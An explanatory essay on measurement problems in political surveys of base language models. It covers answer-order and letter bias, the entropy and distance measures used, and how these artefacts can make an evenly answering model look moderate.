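# Why political surveys give unreliable readings of base language models

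## Base models, political questionnaires and what a score of zero can mean

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that the token comes next. A base model is a language model trained only for this task. Developers make chatbots by training base models further on instructions, demonstrations or human preferences. The resulting instruction-tuned models answer users instead of just continuing their text.

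On political questionnaires, instruction-tuned models mostly score left of centre and base models mostly score near the middle. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) found this for five base models on eleven tests, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for three base models on items from a large US election survey. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the partisan lean of chatbots comes mainly from training after the base-model stage. Rozado calls his similar results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive", because his base models so often failed to answer coherently. Which of them is right depends on what we can infer about a model from a score near zero.

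### A survey question as text to continue

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes both stages of training for one family of models. OpenAI first trained GPT-3, a base model, to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. It then hired labelers to write examples of good replies and rank several of the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and adjusted GPT-3 so that its outputs would rank highly, which produced the instruction-tuned InstructGPT. This second stage took less than 2% of the computation and data of the first. Yet the labelers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

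Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT to Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it guesses at a pattern as though the request were text on a random web page. InstructGPT produced one simple sentence about people who went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see.

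A survey item (one question or statement, with its permitted answers) can also be continued in several ways. Suppose the prompt is the statement "the freer the market, the freer the people", followed by four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On a page that reproduces the questionnaire, another statement comes next. On a blog, the next text may be a paragraph complaining that the wording is loaded, and on a results page it may be a list of the options with percentages. In a forum thread, it may be one person's answer followed by another's. A base model that gives each of these continuations some probability is doing what it was trained to do. Only the forum thread contains an answer, and the prompt doesn't specify whose answer it is.

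In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked four base models and six instruction-tuned ones to rate short descriptions of people, replying only with a number. The base models produced far more invalid answers, meaning replies that cannot be matched to a permitted answer. Many wrote text outside the requested format, and they tended to list several of the options. The descriptions dealt with hiring, wages, housing and social distance rather than politics, but the problem was with the answer format, and there is little reason to think that using political statements would fix it.

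A base model is more likely to give a usable answer when the prompt resembles a document in which an answer comes next. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) put each question into an interview transcript that ends just after the word "PARTICIPANT". With this prompt, between 79% and 87% of the replies from their three base models were usable on average.

### The questionnaires and their scores

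Much of this research uses the Political Compass Test, a popular online test of 62 statements. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) count 14 statements on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 7 on one's country and the world, 6 on sex and 5 on religion. For each statement, the taker chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test weights the answers and adds them up to place the taker on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, with zero at the centre of each.

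*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the test, concedes that a fixed-choice format on two axes loses much of what a political view contains. It defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites Rozado's finding that models' leanings keep their direction across different questionnaires. That defence is reasonable for chatbots with a marked lean, but weaker for a model at the centre, because it has no lean that could be checked against other questionnaires.

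The other main source of items is the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Researchers have drawn on its surveys directly and through OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew questions that *My Answer is C* (2024), among others, uses. Most Pew questions do not come with a left-right score. Instead, the researcher compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of answers that real people gave. One common measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

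TVD = ½ Σ |human share − model share|

Suppose the public splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four options, while a model's answers split evenly at 25% each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, and the distance is 0.20. A score of zero on this measure means that the model's answers match the public's exactly, not that the model is at the political centre.

However, an even spread of answers can also score fairly well on this measure. On 59 economic questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, Grief-Albert and colleagues found average distances of 0.248 to 0.274 for the base models' written answers, compared with 0.271 for a reference that gives every option the same share. The base models beat that reference more clearly on Wasserstein distance (0.415 to 0.457, against 0.582), which also counts how many options away the misplaced answers lie. The models' answers therefore carried information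 about opinion, but one of the two standard measures hardly reflects it.

### Three ways of getting an answer

In a log-probability reading, the researcher ends the prompt where the answer should come and, instead of having the model write one, takes its next-token probabilities for the permitted answers and rescales them to sum to one. If "A" has a probability of 0.03 and "B" has 0.02, the reading is 60% for A and 40% for B. It omits the other 0.95, which the model assigned to other continuations. Order and label bias, a preference for an answer because of its position or letter rather than its content, can also distort the reading. Grief-Albert and colleagues suspect such a bias in one base model with 14 billion parameters, whose readings were hardly closer to the public's answers than an even spread across the options would be.

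In a sampling reading, the model writes an answer, usually several times, and each answer is then classified. This is often done by a stance classifier, a second model that decides whether a reply agrees, disagrees or is neutral, or which option it comes closest to. The classifier also makes errors. In the interview study, it chose the same category as a human annotator for 74% of a sample of replies. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that an instruction-tuned model, given the same persona and question, returned the same answer every time on more than half of the items in a public-opinion benchmark. This collapse was worse than in the corresponding base model in every family they could compare. Readers therefore can't conclude from varied answers that a base model lacks information about opinion, or from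 a repeated answer that a chatbot holds a conviction.

Forced choice is any prompt or scoring rule that makes every reply count as one of the permitted answers. A log-probability reading can force a choice through its rescaling, and a sampling reading can do so through the wording of the prompt. Rozado wrapped each item in a request to choose, with endings such as "I select the answer:", and repeated an item up to ten times until he had a valid reply. Where that failed and the test accepted no blanks, his script picked an answer at random. Forcing can hide how often a model would otherwise give no valid answer. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten chat models the Political Compass statements and options with no instruction to pick one, even the most compliant model left about a quarter of the items without a valid answer, and four of the ten gave no valid answers at all. They argue that a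 side a model takes only under pressure is weak evidence about the model. The worry is slightly different with a base model, for which the instruction to choose is just more text to continue.

Any of these readings should be judged by its reliability and validity. A reading is reliable if it stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as a second run or a harmless rewording. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

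Röttger and colleagues found poor reliability in the two chat models they examined most closely. When they asked Mistral 7B how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective" on them, its score moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) on the two axes. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across ten such rewordings. Rozado replies that the chatbots in his study got similar scores on every retake, with a median variation of 6.7% of the score. Both results can be true because the two studies varied the wording differently. Rozado randomly chose new wording to surround each item, so the effects of wording would tend to average out within a single test, and the total could stay steady even if individual answers changed. Röttger and colleagues applied one rewording to the whole test, which let its effect add up.

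A survey can be invalid even when a model's answers are consistent. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how researchers gave seven chatbots both the Political Compass Test and Pew's 16-question Political Typology Quiz. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, scored clearly to the right of its earlier Political Compass result, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". At least one of the two tests was measuring something other than a general political position.

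### Five test takers with the same score

A small invented test shows what a score of zero can mean. Agreeing is the left-wing answer to four of its eight statements and the right-wing answer to the other four. Each left-wing answer scores −1 and each right-wing answer +1, so the total runs from −8 to +8. In each group of four, two statements are about the economy and two are about crime, and each pair has one mild statement ("the rich should pay a little more tax") and one strong one ("the state should own every large company"). Five respondents take the test.

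| Taker | Left-worded statements | Right-worded statements | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | agrees with the 2 mild ones (−2), rejects the 2 strong ones (+2) | agrees with the 2 mild ones (+2), rejects the 2 strong ones (−2) | 0 |
| Left on the economy, right on crime | agrees on the economy (−2), disagrees on crime (+2) | disagrees on the economy (−2), agrees on crime (+2) | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | random | random | 0 on average |
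| Agrees with everything | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Always picks option A | A is "agree" on 2 (−2) and "disagree" on 2 (+2) | A is "agree" on 2 (+2) and "disagree" on 2 (−2) | 0 |

The coin-flipper scores exactly zero in 27% of runs and between −2 and +2 in 71%. The problem is worse on longer tests. If a test had 62 such statements, each scored on a scale from −1 to +1, the coin-flipper's average answer would fall within a quarter of a point of zero in about 19 runs out of 20. Someone who looked only at the totals might well mistake these random answers for stable centrist views.

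A test taker who agrees with every statement shows agreement bias. Survey designers balance left-worded and right-worded statements so that this habit won't look like a political lean, but the balance makes it look like moderation instead.

The taker who always picks option A scores zero only because of how the answers are ordered. If A were "agree" on every statement, this taker would give the same answers as the one who agrees with everything. If A were always the left-wing answer, it would score −8, as a perfect left-winger would. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop one base model that behaved this way, Mistral Nemo, because it answered "Support" to every item when that option came first and "Oppose" to every item when the order was reversed.

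The spread of the answers does not help explain a score of zero either. Aldahoul and colleagues code each survey answer as +1 or −1 and treat the variance of a taker's answers as a measure of ideological inconsistency. With this coding, the variance is 1 − m², where m is the average answer, so it depends only on that average. Any taker whose total is zero has a variance of exactly 1, whether the answers came from mild views, strong views or random choice.

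A researcher has to vary the test and look at individual answers to tell the five test-takers apart. Running the test again exposes the coin-flipper. Reversing a statement's meaning exposes the test-taker who agrees with everything, and swapping the order of the options exposes the one who always picks option A. Scoring the economy and crime separately reveals strong views that cancelled out in the total. Repetition is the weakest of these checks because the test-taker who agrees with everything gives the same answers each time, and those answers are perfectly reliable but have no validity.

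### Which of them is the base model?

A base model that scores near zero could be any of these takers. Political scientists face a similar problem with voters. As Aldahoul and colleagues recount, a voter can look moderate by having no opinions, moderate opinions, or strong opinions that offset each other. One group of researchers concluded that most apparent moderates hold centrist views on individual issues. Another replied that this conclusion was an artefact of the statistical model, and that offsetting strong opinions describe most American voters better. If this is still disputed for people, who can be assumed to understand that they are being asked questions, a single score is not enough to settle it for a base model.

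Rozado notes the ambiguity and suggests that his base models' scores reflect views from both ends of the political spectrum that cancel out. His evidence is too weak to support this, because the scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of randomly chosen answers.

Each of the five takers is one person, but a base model has learned from the writing of a great many people and may write as a different one each time it continues a transcript. Suppose that in a hundred continuations, half the respondents are committed left-wingers who score −8 and half are committed right-wingers who score +8. The average is zero, and every statement gets fifty agreements and fifty disagreements, just as it would from a hundred people flipping coins. The two groups differ only in how each person's answers relate to one another, which a researcher cannot see when presenting each item in isolation, as Rozado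 did.

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer some evidence that base models do not simply answer at random. When they added an earlier line to the transcript in which the participant states a group membership, such as being a Democrat, the answers shifted with it. The differences between six such groups tracked those among real Americans (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75) but were roughly 70% as large. However, the added line also specified who was speaking, which an ordinary questionnaire prompt does not, so the result does not settle what produces a score near zero when the speaker is unspecified.

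## Pew questions read from answer probabilities, 2022 to 2023

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) brought the claim that base models resemble political moderates into the research literature. The team tested nine models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs had released between 2020 and 2022. They classify four as base models: ada and davinci, a small and a large version of GPT-3 (350 million and 175 billion parameters), and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo (17 billion and 178 billion). The other five had further training on instructions or human feedback. The team warns that j1-grande may have had some instruction training too, since the developers published few details. Santurkar (2023) described the models as already "pretty old" in a talk with the same title that September.

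A few months before Santurkar and colleagues' paper, Perez, Ringer and colleagues' *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) tested models on contentious statements written by other language models. Santurkar and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that models trained on human feedback often lean left, but not for any result about base models. Their own claim about moderates comes from survey data.

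### From option letters to opinions

Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. Thousands of people answered each poll. Pew also recorded traits such as their income, religion and self-described ideology, so the team could calculate the share of people who chose each answer in each of 60 groups. Many of the questions have little to do with politics. They ask how often people worry about debt, whether organic vegetables are healthier, or how reliably digital assistants respond to commands. A model whose answers are closest to those of moderates therefore resembles self-described moderates across all of these subjects, which is different from scoring as a centrist on a political test.

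Santurkar and colleagues gave the models one question at a time and recorded the log-probability of each option letter. Their example is a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. For text-davinci-003, a tuned model, the log-probabilities are −0.6 for A ("a great deal"), −0.8 for B ("a fair amount"), −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. Exponentiating them gives 0.55, 0.45 and two numbers close to zero. After rescaling, the model's "opinion" is 55% for A and 45% for B.

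Before rescaling, the substantive options received at least 30% of the probability on average, and notably more in the tuned models. The team offers this as a check that the readings are "meaningful and not just noise", but it is a weak one, because a model can put nearly all its probability on the letters and still divide it among them regardless of the question. In the talk, Santurkar likened the method to sampling many responses from the model. At 30%, that comparison holds only if one discards about seven samples in ten. Santurkar and colleagues also caution in a policy brief on the study that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model writes in an open-ended exchange.

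The last option was usually "Refused". Because it doesn't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", the team removed it before rescaling and reported it separately. The four base models gave "Refused" between 13% and 21% of the probability they assigned to the answer letters, compared with about 2% to 4% for the three text-davinci models and 1.5% of human answers. The team describes the refusal rates of all the models as low, but the base models' figures may reflect probability spread over the letters more than any tendency to decline the question. A model that divided its probability equally among four substantive options and "Refused" would give "Refused" 20%.

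OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely next tokens, and AI21's for only the top ten. If an option's letter was missing from the list, the team gave it either the smallest probability on the list or all the probability left over, whichever was less. For example, if the ten listed tokens add up to 0.90 and the least likely of them has 0.01, the missing letter gets 0.01, even if its true probability was a hundred times smaller. Because this rule gives a missing option the highest probability it could have had, it tends to make a model's answers look more evenly spread than they were.

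### The alignment score

If the whole public answers "a great deal", total variation distance is 1 whether a model always answers "a fair amount" or always answers "not at all". The team therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the least movement, in steps along the scale, needed to turn one set of answers into the other.

Take again a public that splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four options, and a model that gives each option 25%. To turn the model's answers into the public's, 15 points have to move from the second option to the first, 20 from the third to the second, and 15 from the fourth to the third. That is 50 points moving one step each, or a distance of 0.50. The largest possible distance on this scale is 3, when one side always picks the first option and the other always picks the last. Dividing 0.50 by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.83. The alignment score is the average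 of this number over all the questions:

alignment = average of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of answer options, excluding "Refused". A score of 1 means a perfect match. If the last option is something like "neither", the team places it in the middle of the scale.

This score favors spread-out answers. In the example, a model that always gave the public's most popular answer would score 0.67, well below the 0.83 of the model that ignored the question. Always giving the least popular answer would score 0.33. An even spread scores at least 0.5 on every question, whatever the public thinks. The paper's appendix describes a random baseline that picks a single option for each question. In the example, this baseline would average 0.58, so a base model could easily beat it without containing any more information about opinion than an even spread does.

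### Which groups came closest

All four base models aligned most closely with moderates. The table shows how closely they and two tuned models aligned with each of five ideological groups.

| Group | ada | davinci | j1-grande | j1-jumbo | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.661 |
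| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.780 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.814 | 0.804 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.788 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.711 |

The differences within each base model's column are small. For davinci, moderates lead by 0.018, or about a twentieth of a step per question on a four-point scale. For j1-grande, they lead the very conservative by 0.005.

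The base models were also closest to people with family incomes under $30,000 and to people who had not finished high school. For davinci, both groups scored 0.801, compared with 0.777 for incomes of $100,000 or more and 0.775 for postgraduates. Santurkar and colleagues name Protestants and Roman Catholics as the closest religious groups, though in their table people who are "nothing in particular" are marginally closer than both for ada and j1-grande. All four models were closest to people who called themselves "something else" when offered Republican, Democrat or Independent.

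The profile also varied by topic. When the team split the questions into 23 topics, the group that a base model matched best overall was its best match on only 56% to 62% of them, averaged over the demographic traits.

The tuned text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals, and its scores rose with income and education, while the base models' scores fell. Comparing it with davinci does not show the effect of tuning alone, because OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002, which was built on a different model, code-davinci-002. AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta, a tuned version of j1-grande, stayed closest to moderates. The base j1-grande was slightly closer to the very conservative than to the very liberal, but this difference disappeared in the tuned version. OpenAI's small tuned model, text-ada-001, was closest to conservatives, by 0.001. The move towards liberals was therefore clear in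 two of the five tuned models, and we cannot compare either with its own base version.

Tuning also made answers more concentrated, which lowers the score whichever side they favour. *The Politics of Language Models*, a summary of the study, reports that davinci scored 0.791 against the whole public and text-davinci-003 scored 0.700. The least typical of the 60 human groups scored 0.865. Text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, including approval of Joe Biden, so the team also compared it with each group's most common answers instead of the group's full spread. On that comparison, it matched the usual answers of liberals and moderates much better. Base models therefore score as more representative of the public partly because their answers are more spread out.

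### The inference to training data

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models may resemble one another because developers trained them all on snapshots of the internet, so they imitate similar pools of writers, but they did not examine the training text. The results fit this explanation poorly. Among educational groups, the base models best matched people who never finished high school, who presumably wrote a small part of the web. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simpler explanation based on the same Pew data, that the models best match the groups whose own answers are closest to evenly spread.

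To explain the results for OpenAI's tuned models, Santurkar and colleagues point to the crowdworkers who supplied feedback for InstructGPT. These workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. The tuned models matched that age group poorly, but the base models did too, so the crowdworkers can't be the whole reason. The researchers add that they cannot conclude their method recovers who the crowdworkers were, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its production models.

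The finding about base models changed slightly as it reached the public. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) reported that models trained on the internet alone tend towards "less educated, lower income, or conservative points of view". For ada and the two AI21 base models, conservative groups came second, behind moderates. For davinci, liberals came second by 0.001. A headline writer could therefore call the models moderate or conservative, depending on whether they looked at first place or second.

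### The robustness checks

To test whether option order mattered, the team shuffled the options of each question once and gave every model the same shuffled version. The base models all remained closest to moderates, though ada's margin between moderates and the very conservative fell to 0.002. This rules out the original order as the source of the result. The result could still come from models spreading probability evenly across the options, since a model that does this gives the same reading in any order. A single shuffle also doesn't remove a preference for the letter A from an individual answer, because it only changes which option benefits.

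The team also varied the prompt on a subset of 500 questions, adding an instruction to select one option, with or without a sample question and answer. They conclude that the ranking of the models and the groups they match did not change. The large gap between the base models and the text-davinci models did remain, but the ranking among the base models changed. With the sample included, davinci's overall score rose from 0.793 to 0.852 while ada's rose only from 0.826 to 0.832, which put davinci ahead. This harmless addition to the prompt moved davinci's score by more than twice the difference between the scores for its best-matched and worst-matched ideological groups.

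In a further experiment, the team told the models to answer as a member of a group, such as Democrats. Every model except ada came somewhat closer to the answers of the groups it was given. However, for each question the team tried three ways of stating the group and kept whichever matched best, which raises the score even if the differences between the three are due to chance. A neutral instruction that named no group had also already raised davinci's score, so the gains do not show how much the base models used the information about who was answering.

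## Census questions with the answer order randomised, 2023 to 2024

A model's answers to an opinion survey can't be checked against an outside fact. An even split on gun laws might mean that the model reflects a divided public, or that the question had no influence on the answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks households about matters such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income. The Bureau's data give the true shares, which vary widely between questions. The population is split almost evenly by sex, whereas most people who were asked if they had given birth in the past twelve months said "No". A model that drew on what it had learned about Americans would be near 50/50 on the question about sex and mostly answer "No" to the question about births.

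The study first circulated in 2023 and appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The team gave 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 survey to 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, and compared their answers with the records of about 3.2 million people. The base models include GPT-2, GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the tuned ones include GPT-4 and the chat versions of Llama.

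The team read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had done with Pew questions. They asked each question separately and referred to "this person" without describing anyone, so the best guess would have matched each answer's share in the population.

### A preference for the letter A

To measure how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answers, the team used normalised entropy:

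H = − Σ p ln p / ln k

Here p is the probability of each answer and k is the number of answers. H is 1 when all answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer has all the probability. H changes little when the answers are close to equally likely. With two answers, a 60/40 split still scores 0.97, while a 90/10 split scores 0.47.

With the options in their original order, the entropy of each base model's answers was about the same on every question, including those on sex and recent births. Entropy varied far more between models, and rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Small models put most of their probability on one answer, while the largest often spread it almost evenly across the options. If the answers reflected what the models had learned about the population, entropy should have varied more between questions than between models.

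Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to the letters. To check, they moved the answers around while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that "male" was A in half of the prompts and B in the other half. For questions with up to six answers they ran every possible order, which makes 720 orders for six answers. For longer questions they ran at most 5,000, and for OpenAI's models, where each query costs money, at most 50. They then calculated what they call A-bias:

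A-bias = P(chosen label is A) − 1/k

The probability is an average over all the orders. A model that responds only to content has an A-bias of zero, because every answer is labelled A equally often. On a question with two answers, the A-bias ranges from −0.5 for a model that never picks A to +0.5 for one that always does. With four answers, the range is −0.25 to +0.75.

Every model showed a substantial bias toward the answer labelled A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. This explains the link between size and entropy. A small model that nearly always picks A has an entropy near zero whatever the question, and as the bias weakens in larger models, probability spreads to the other letters. The bias also makes individual results close to meaningless. Depending on which answer came first, GPT-2 could appear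 to represent a population with far too many men or far too many women. Instruction-tuned models were about as biased toward A as the base models.

In these prompts A was always the first option, so the bias could have come from either the letter or the position. The team separated the two in five families of models by also shuffling which letter went with which position. Both effects were statistically significant on most questions, but the letter effect was more common and shrank less as models got larger. The team guessed that models give "A" extra probability because so many English sentences begin with the word "a". When they replaced the letter B with "I", which begins even more sentences, the small models' bias shifted to "I". Using labels of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the letter bias but increased the position bias.

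The same bias affects questions that have right answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave 20 models exam questions. When they moved all the correct answers to option A, the accuracy of the base model LLaMA 30B rose from 53% to 68%, and when they moved them to D, it fell to 41%. Removing the letters notably reduced the bias in most cases, which again suggests that the letters cause more of it than the positions do. If a letter can shift an answer that the model often gets right, it can presumably shift a weak political preference more easily.

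No single correction for option bias works for every model. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern of preferred answer letters, even within a family of models trained on the same data. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of option bias as well established but its direction as still disputed.

### Averaging over the orders

The team used a remedy from survey research. They averaged each answer's probability over all the orders and called the result the adjusted response. After this adjustment, base models of every size had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, and nearly all the differences between them disappeared.

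The question about recent births matters most here because people's real answers to it are far from evenly split. A base model that reproduced the population's answers would mostly answer "No". An even split on this question therefore can't come from the model reproducing disagreement among the people it learned from, as it might on a political question.

The finding held across eight changes to the prompt on the models with public weights. The changes included naming the American Community Survey, telling the model to answer as if it lived in a US household, addressing the question to "you", adding an instruction to select one option, and setting the question out as an interview.

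The instruction-tuned models' adjusted answers varied more from question to question, though they generally remained more even than the census answers. To compare answers with populations, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate:

KL(model ‖ population) = Σ m ln(m / p)

In this formula, m is the model's share for an answer and p is the population's. On average over the questions, every model's answers were closer to an even split than to the answers of the United States as a whole or of any of the 50 states. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

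A model can fail that demanding comparison even when its answers carry information about people. Suppose the population splits 70/30 on a question and a model answers 58/42. The model's divergence is 0.013 from an even split and 0.032 from the population, so it counts as closer to an even split. But an even split has a divergence of 0.087 from the population, so the model's answer is still much more accurate than an even split would be. GPT-4's count of 6 out of 25 therefore doesn't show that its other 19 answers were uninformative. The base models' adjusted answers were so close to even that they could carry little such information.

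Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had the models fill in whole questionnaires. After each question, they sampled an answer and added it to a summary at the start of the next prompt, so that later answers could fit earlier ones. They produced 100,000 questionnaires for each model (500 for GPT-4) and trained a classifier to distinguish them from real census records. Its accuracy was above 90% for every model. Accuracy was at least 99% when they used questions from a 2016 US election survey and left out OpenAI's models. The simulated respondents were unrealistic, but the test does not identify how. A classifier can succeed just because some answers are too common, even if the answers within each questionnaire fit together as one person's would.

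### Why an even answerer looks like a moderate

These results suggest an explanation for Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models match moderates best. If a model gives every option the same probability, its distance from a group depends only on how evenly that group's answers are spread, so the group with the most even spread will come out closest.

For a question with four options, the KL divergence of an even model from a group that splits 25/25/25/25 is zero. For a group that splits 70/10/10/10, it is

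0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.70) + 3 × 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.10) = −0.26 + 0.69 = 0.43

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A group with the opposite opinion, at 10/10/10/70, is also at 0.43. The table adds two further groups, and in its last column gives the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues used, on which 1 is a perfect match.

| Group's answers (%) | Normalised entropy | KL divergence of an even model | Alignment score of an even model |
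| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 10 / 10 / 10 / 70 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 45 / 5 / 5 / 45 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Moderates might have the most evenly spread answers because people who call themselves moderates presumably include some who lean each way on any given issue. Committed liberals tend to agree with one another, as do committed conservatives, so each group's answers concentrate on the options it favours.

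In the last row, a group split between the two extremes has fairly low entropy, yet a model that spreads its answers evenly gets a better alignment score with this group than with the group that has a mild lean. The score measures how far answers have to move along the scale, so a group that balances around the middle scores well even if hardly anyone in it holds a middling view. Entropy therefore does not mathematically determine the alignment score, and the explanation needs evidence from real groups.

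Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, with the same alignment score and the same 60 groups. Alignment rose roughly linearly with the entropy of a group's answers, which measures how evenly they are spread across the options. The groups that Santurkar and colleagues had named as the base models' closest matches had the most even answers in their categories: moderates for ideology, people with low incomes for income, and Protestants and Catholics for religion. People aged 65 or over and widowed people, whom they had named as poorly represented, had the least even answers for age and marital status. The pattern also held for about 2,300 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys, with countries in place of American groups.

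The trend was already there before the team averaged over the answer orders, when many models strongly favoured one letter. Over many questions, a model that always picks A ranks groups in the same way as a model that spreads its answers evenly. The KL divergence of the always-A model from a group is −ln p, where p is the share of the group that chose option A. For the evenly split group in the table, this is 1.39 on every question. For a group that always gives 70% to one answer and 10% to each of the other three, it is 0.36 when the favourite is option A and 2.30 when it isn't. If the favourite is option A a quarter of the time, the average is 1.82. The gap between the two groups is 0.43, the same as for the even model. An even model and a model stuck on one letter can therefore both appear moderate, as long as the groups' favourite answers fall equally often in each position.

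The explanation is persuasive because one property of the groups, the entropy of their answers, accounts for the matches on income, religion, age and ideology. Some of it remains an inference. The 43 models did not include the AI21 models from the original Pew study, and the team did not repeat the Pew questions on OpenAI's models because of the cost of queries. They therefore did not test their suggestion that the shift of OpenAI's tuned models towards liberals could also be an artefact of letter and order biases. Three large Llama chat models departed from the trend before adjustment, so entropy does not explain every tuned model's profile. The explanation makes base models' resemblance to moderates weak evidence of their opinions, because a model with no opinions would also resemble moderates.

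### How averaging can hide a preference

These results do not show that the base models have no preferences, because averaging over answer orders can hide a preference. If a model always picks A, every answer gets an adjusted share of exactly 1/k, whatever the model would have chosen without the letters, and the shares are still close to 1/k if it nearly always picks A.

An invented example with two options shows how large the effect can be. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one option's probability to the other's. Log-odds of zero mean 50/50, and log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x). The example model's log-odds are the sum of two parts, 3 in favour of whichever option is labelled A and 0.4 in favour of higher taxes. Without the letters, it would choose higher taxes with a probability of 0.599, a lean that would matter in an election.

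When higher taxes is option A, the log-odds are 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 and the probability of higher taxes is 0.968. When it is option B, the log-odds are 0.4 − 3 = −2.6 and the probability is 0.069. The average is 0.518, with a normalised entropy above 0.99. A researcher who saw only this adjusted average would report that the model has practically no preference. The table shows how the same preference appears smaller as the pull of the letter grows.

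| Log-odds for the letter A | Higher taxes as option A | Higher taxes as option B | Average | A-bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.354 | 0.578 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.168 | 0.542 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.968 | 0.069 | 0.518 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.010 | 0.503 | 0.49 |

Stronger preferences can disappear too. If the log-odds for higher taxes were 2 instead of 0.4, the model would choose them with probability 0.88 without the letters. With log-odds of 5 for the letter A, however, the average over both answer orders would be only 0.52.

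The preference can still be recovered. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities gives (3.4 − 2.6) / 2 = 0.4, and the effect of the letter cancels exactly. Zheng and colleagues based their correction on the same idea. They treat the observed probability of an option as proportional to the model's prior for its letter multiplied by the model's preference for its content. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Over a full set of orders, each answer appears equally often under each letter, so averaging the logarithms for a letter isolates its prior. Dividing the observed probability by that prior leaves the preference for the content. They also observed that averaging the plain probabilities "remarkably flattens" the models' answers.

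This correction assumes that the preference for the content stays the same in every order. Zheng and colleagues could check their results on exam questions against the right answers, and accuracy usually improved, but political opinions have no right answers to check against. The method also needs accurate values for very small probabilities. OpenAI's interface gave Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues only the five most likely tokens, and an average of logarithms would be very sensitive to the value they filled in for a missing letter. If a service returns only text, the researcher would have to sample hundreds of answers to estimate a probability of 1%. *GYROval* calls reordering the options the only workable remedy in that case.

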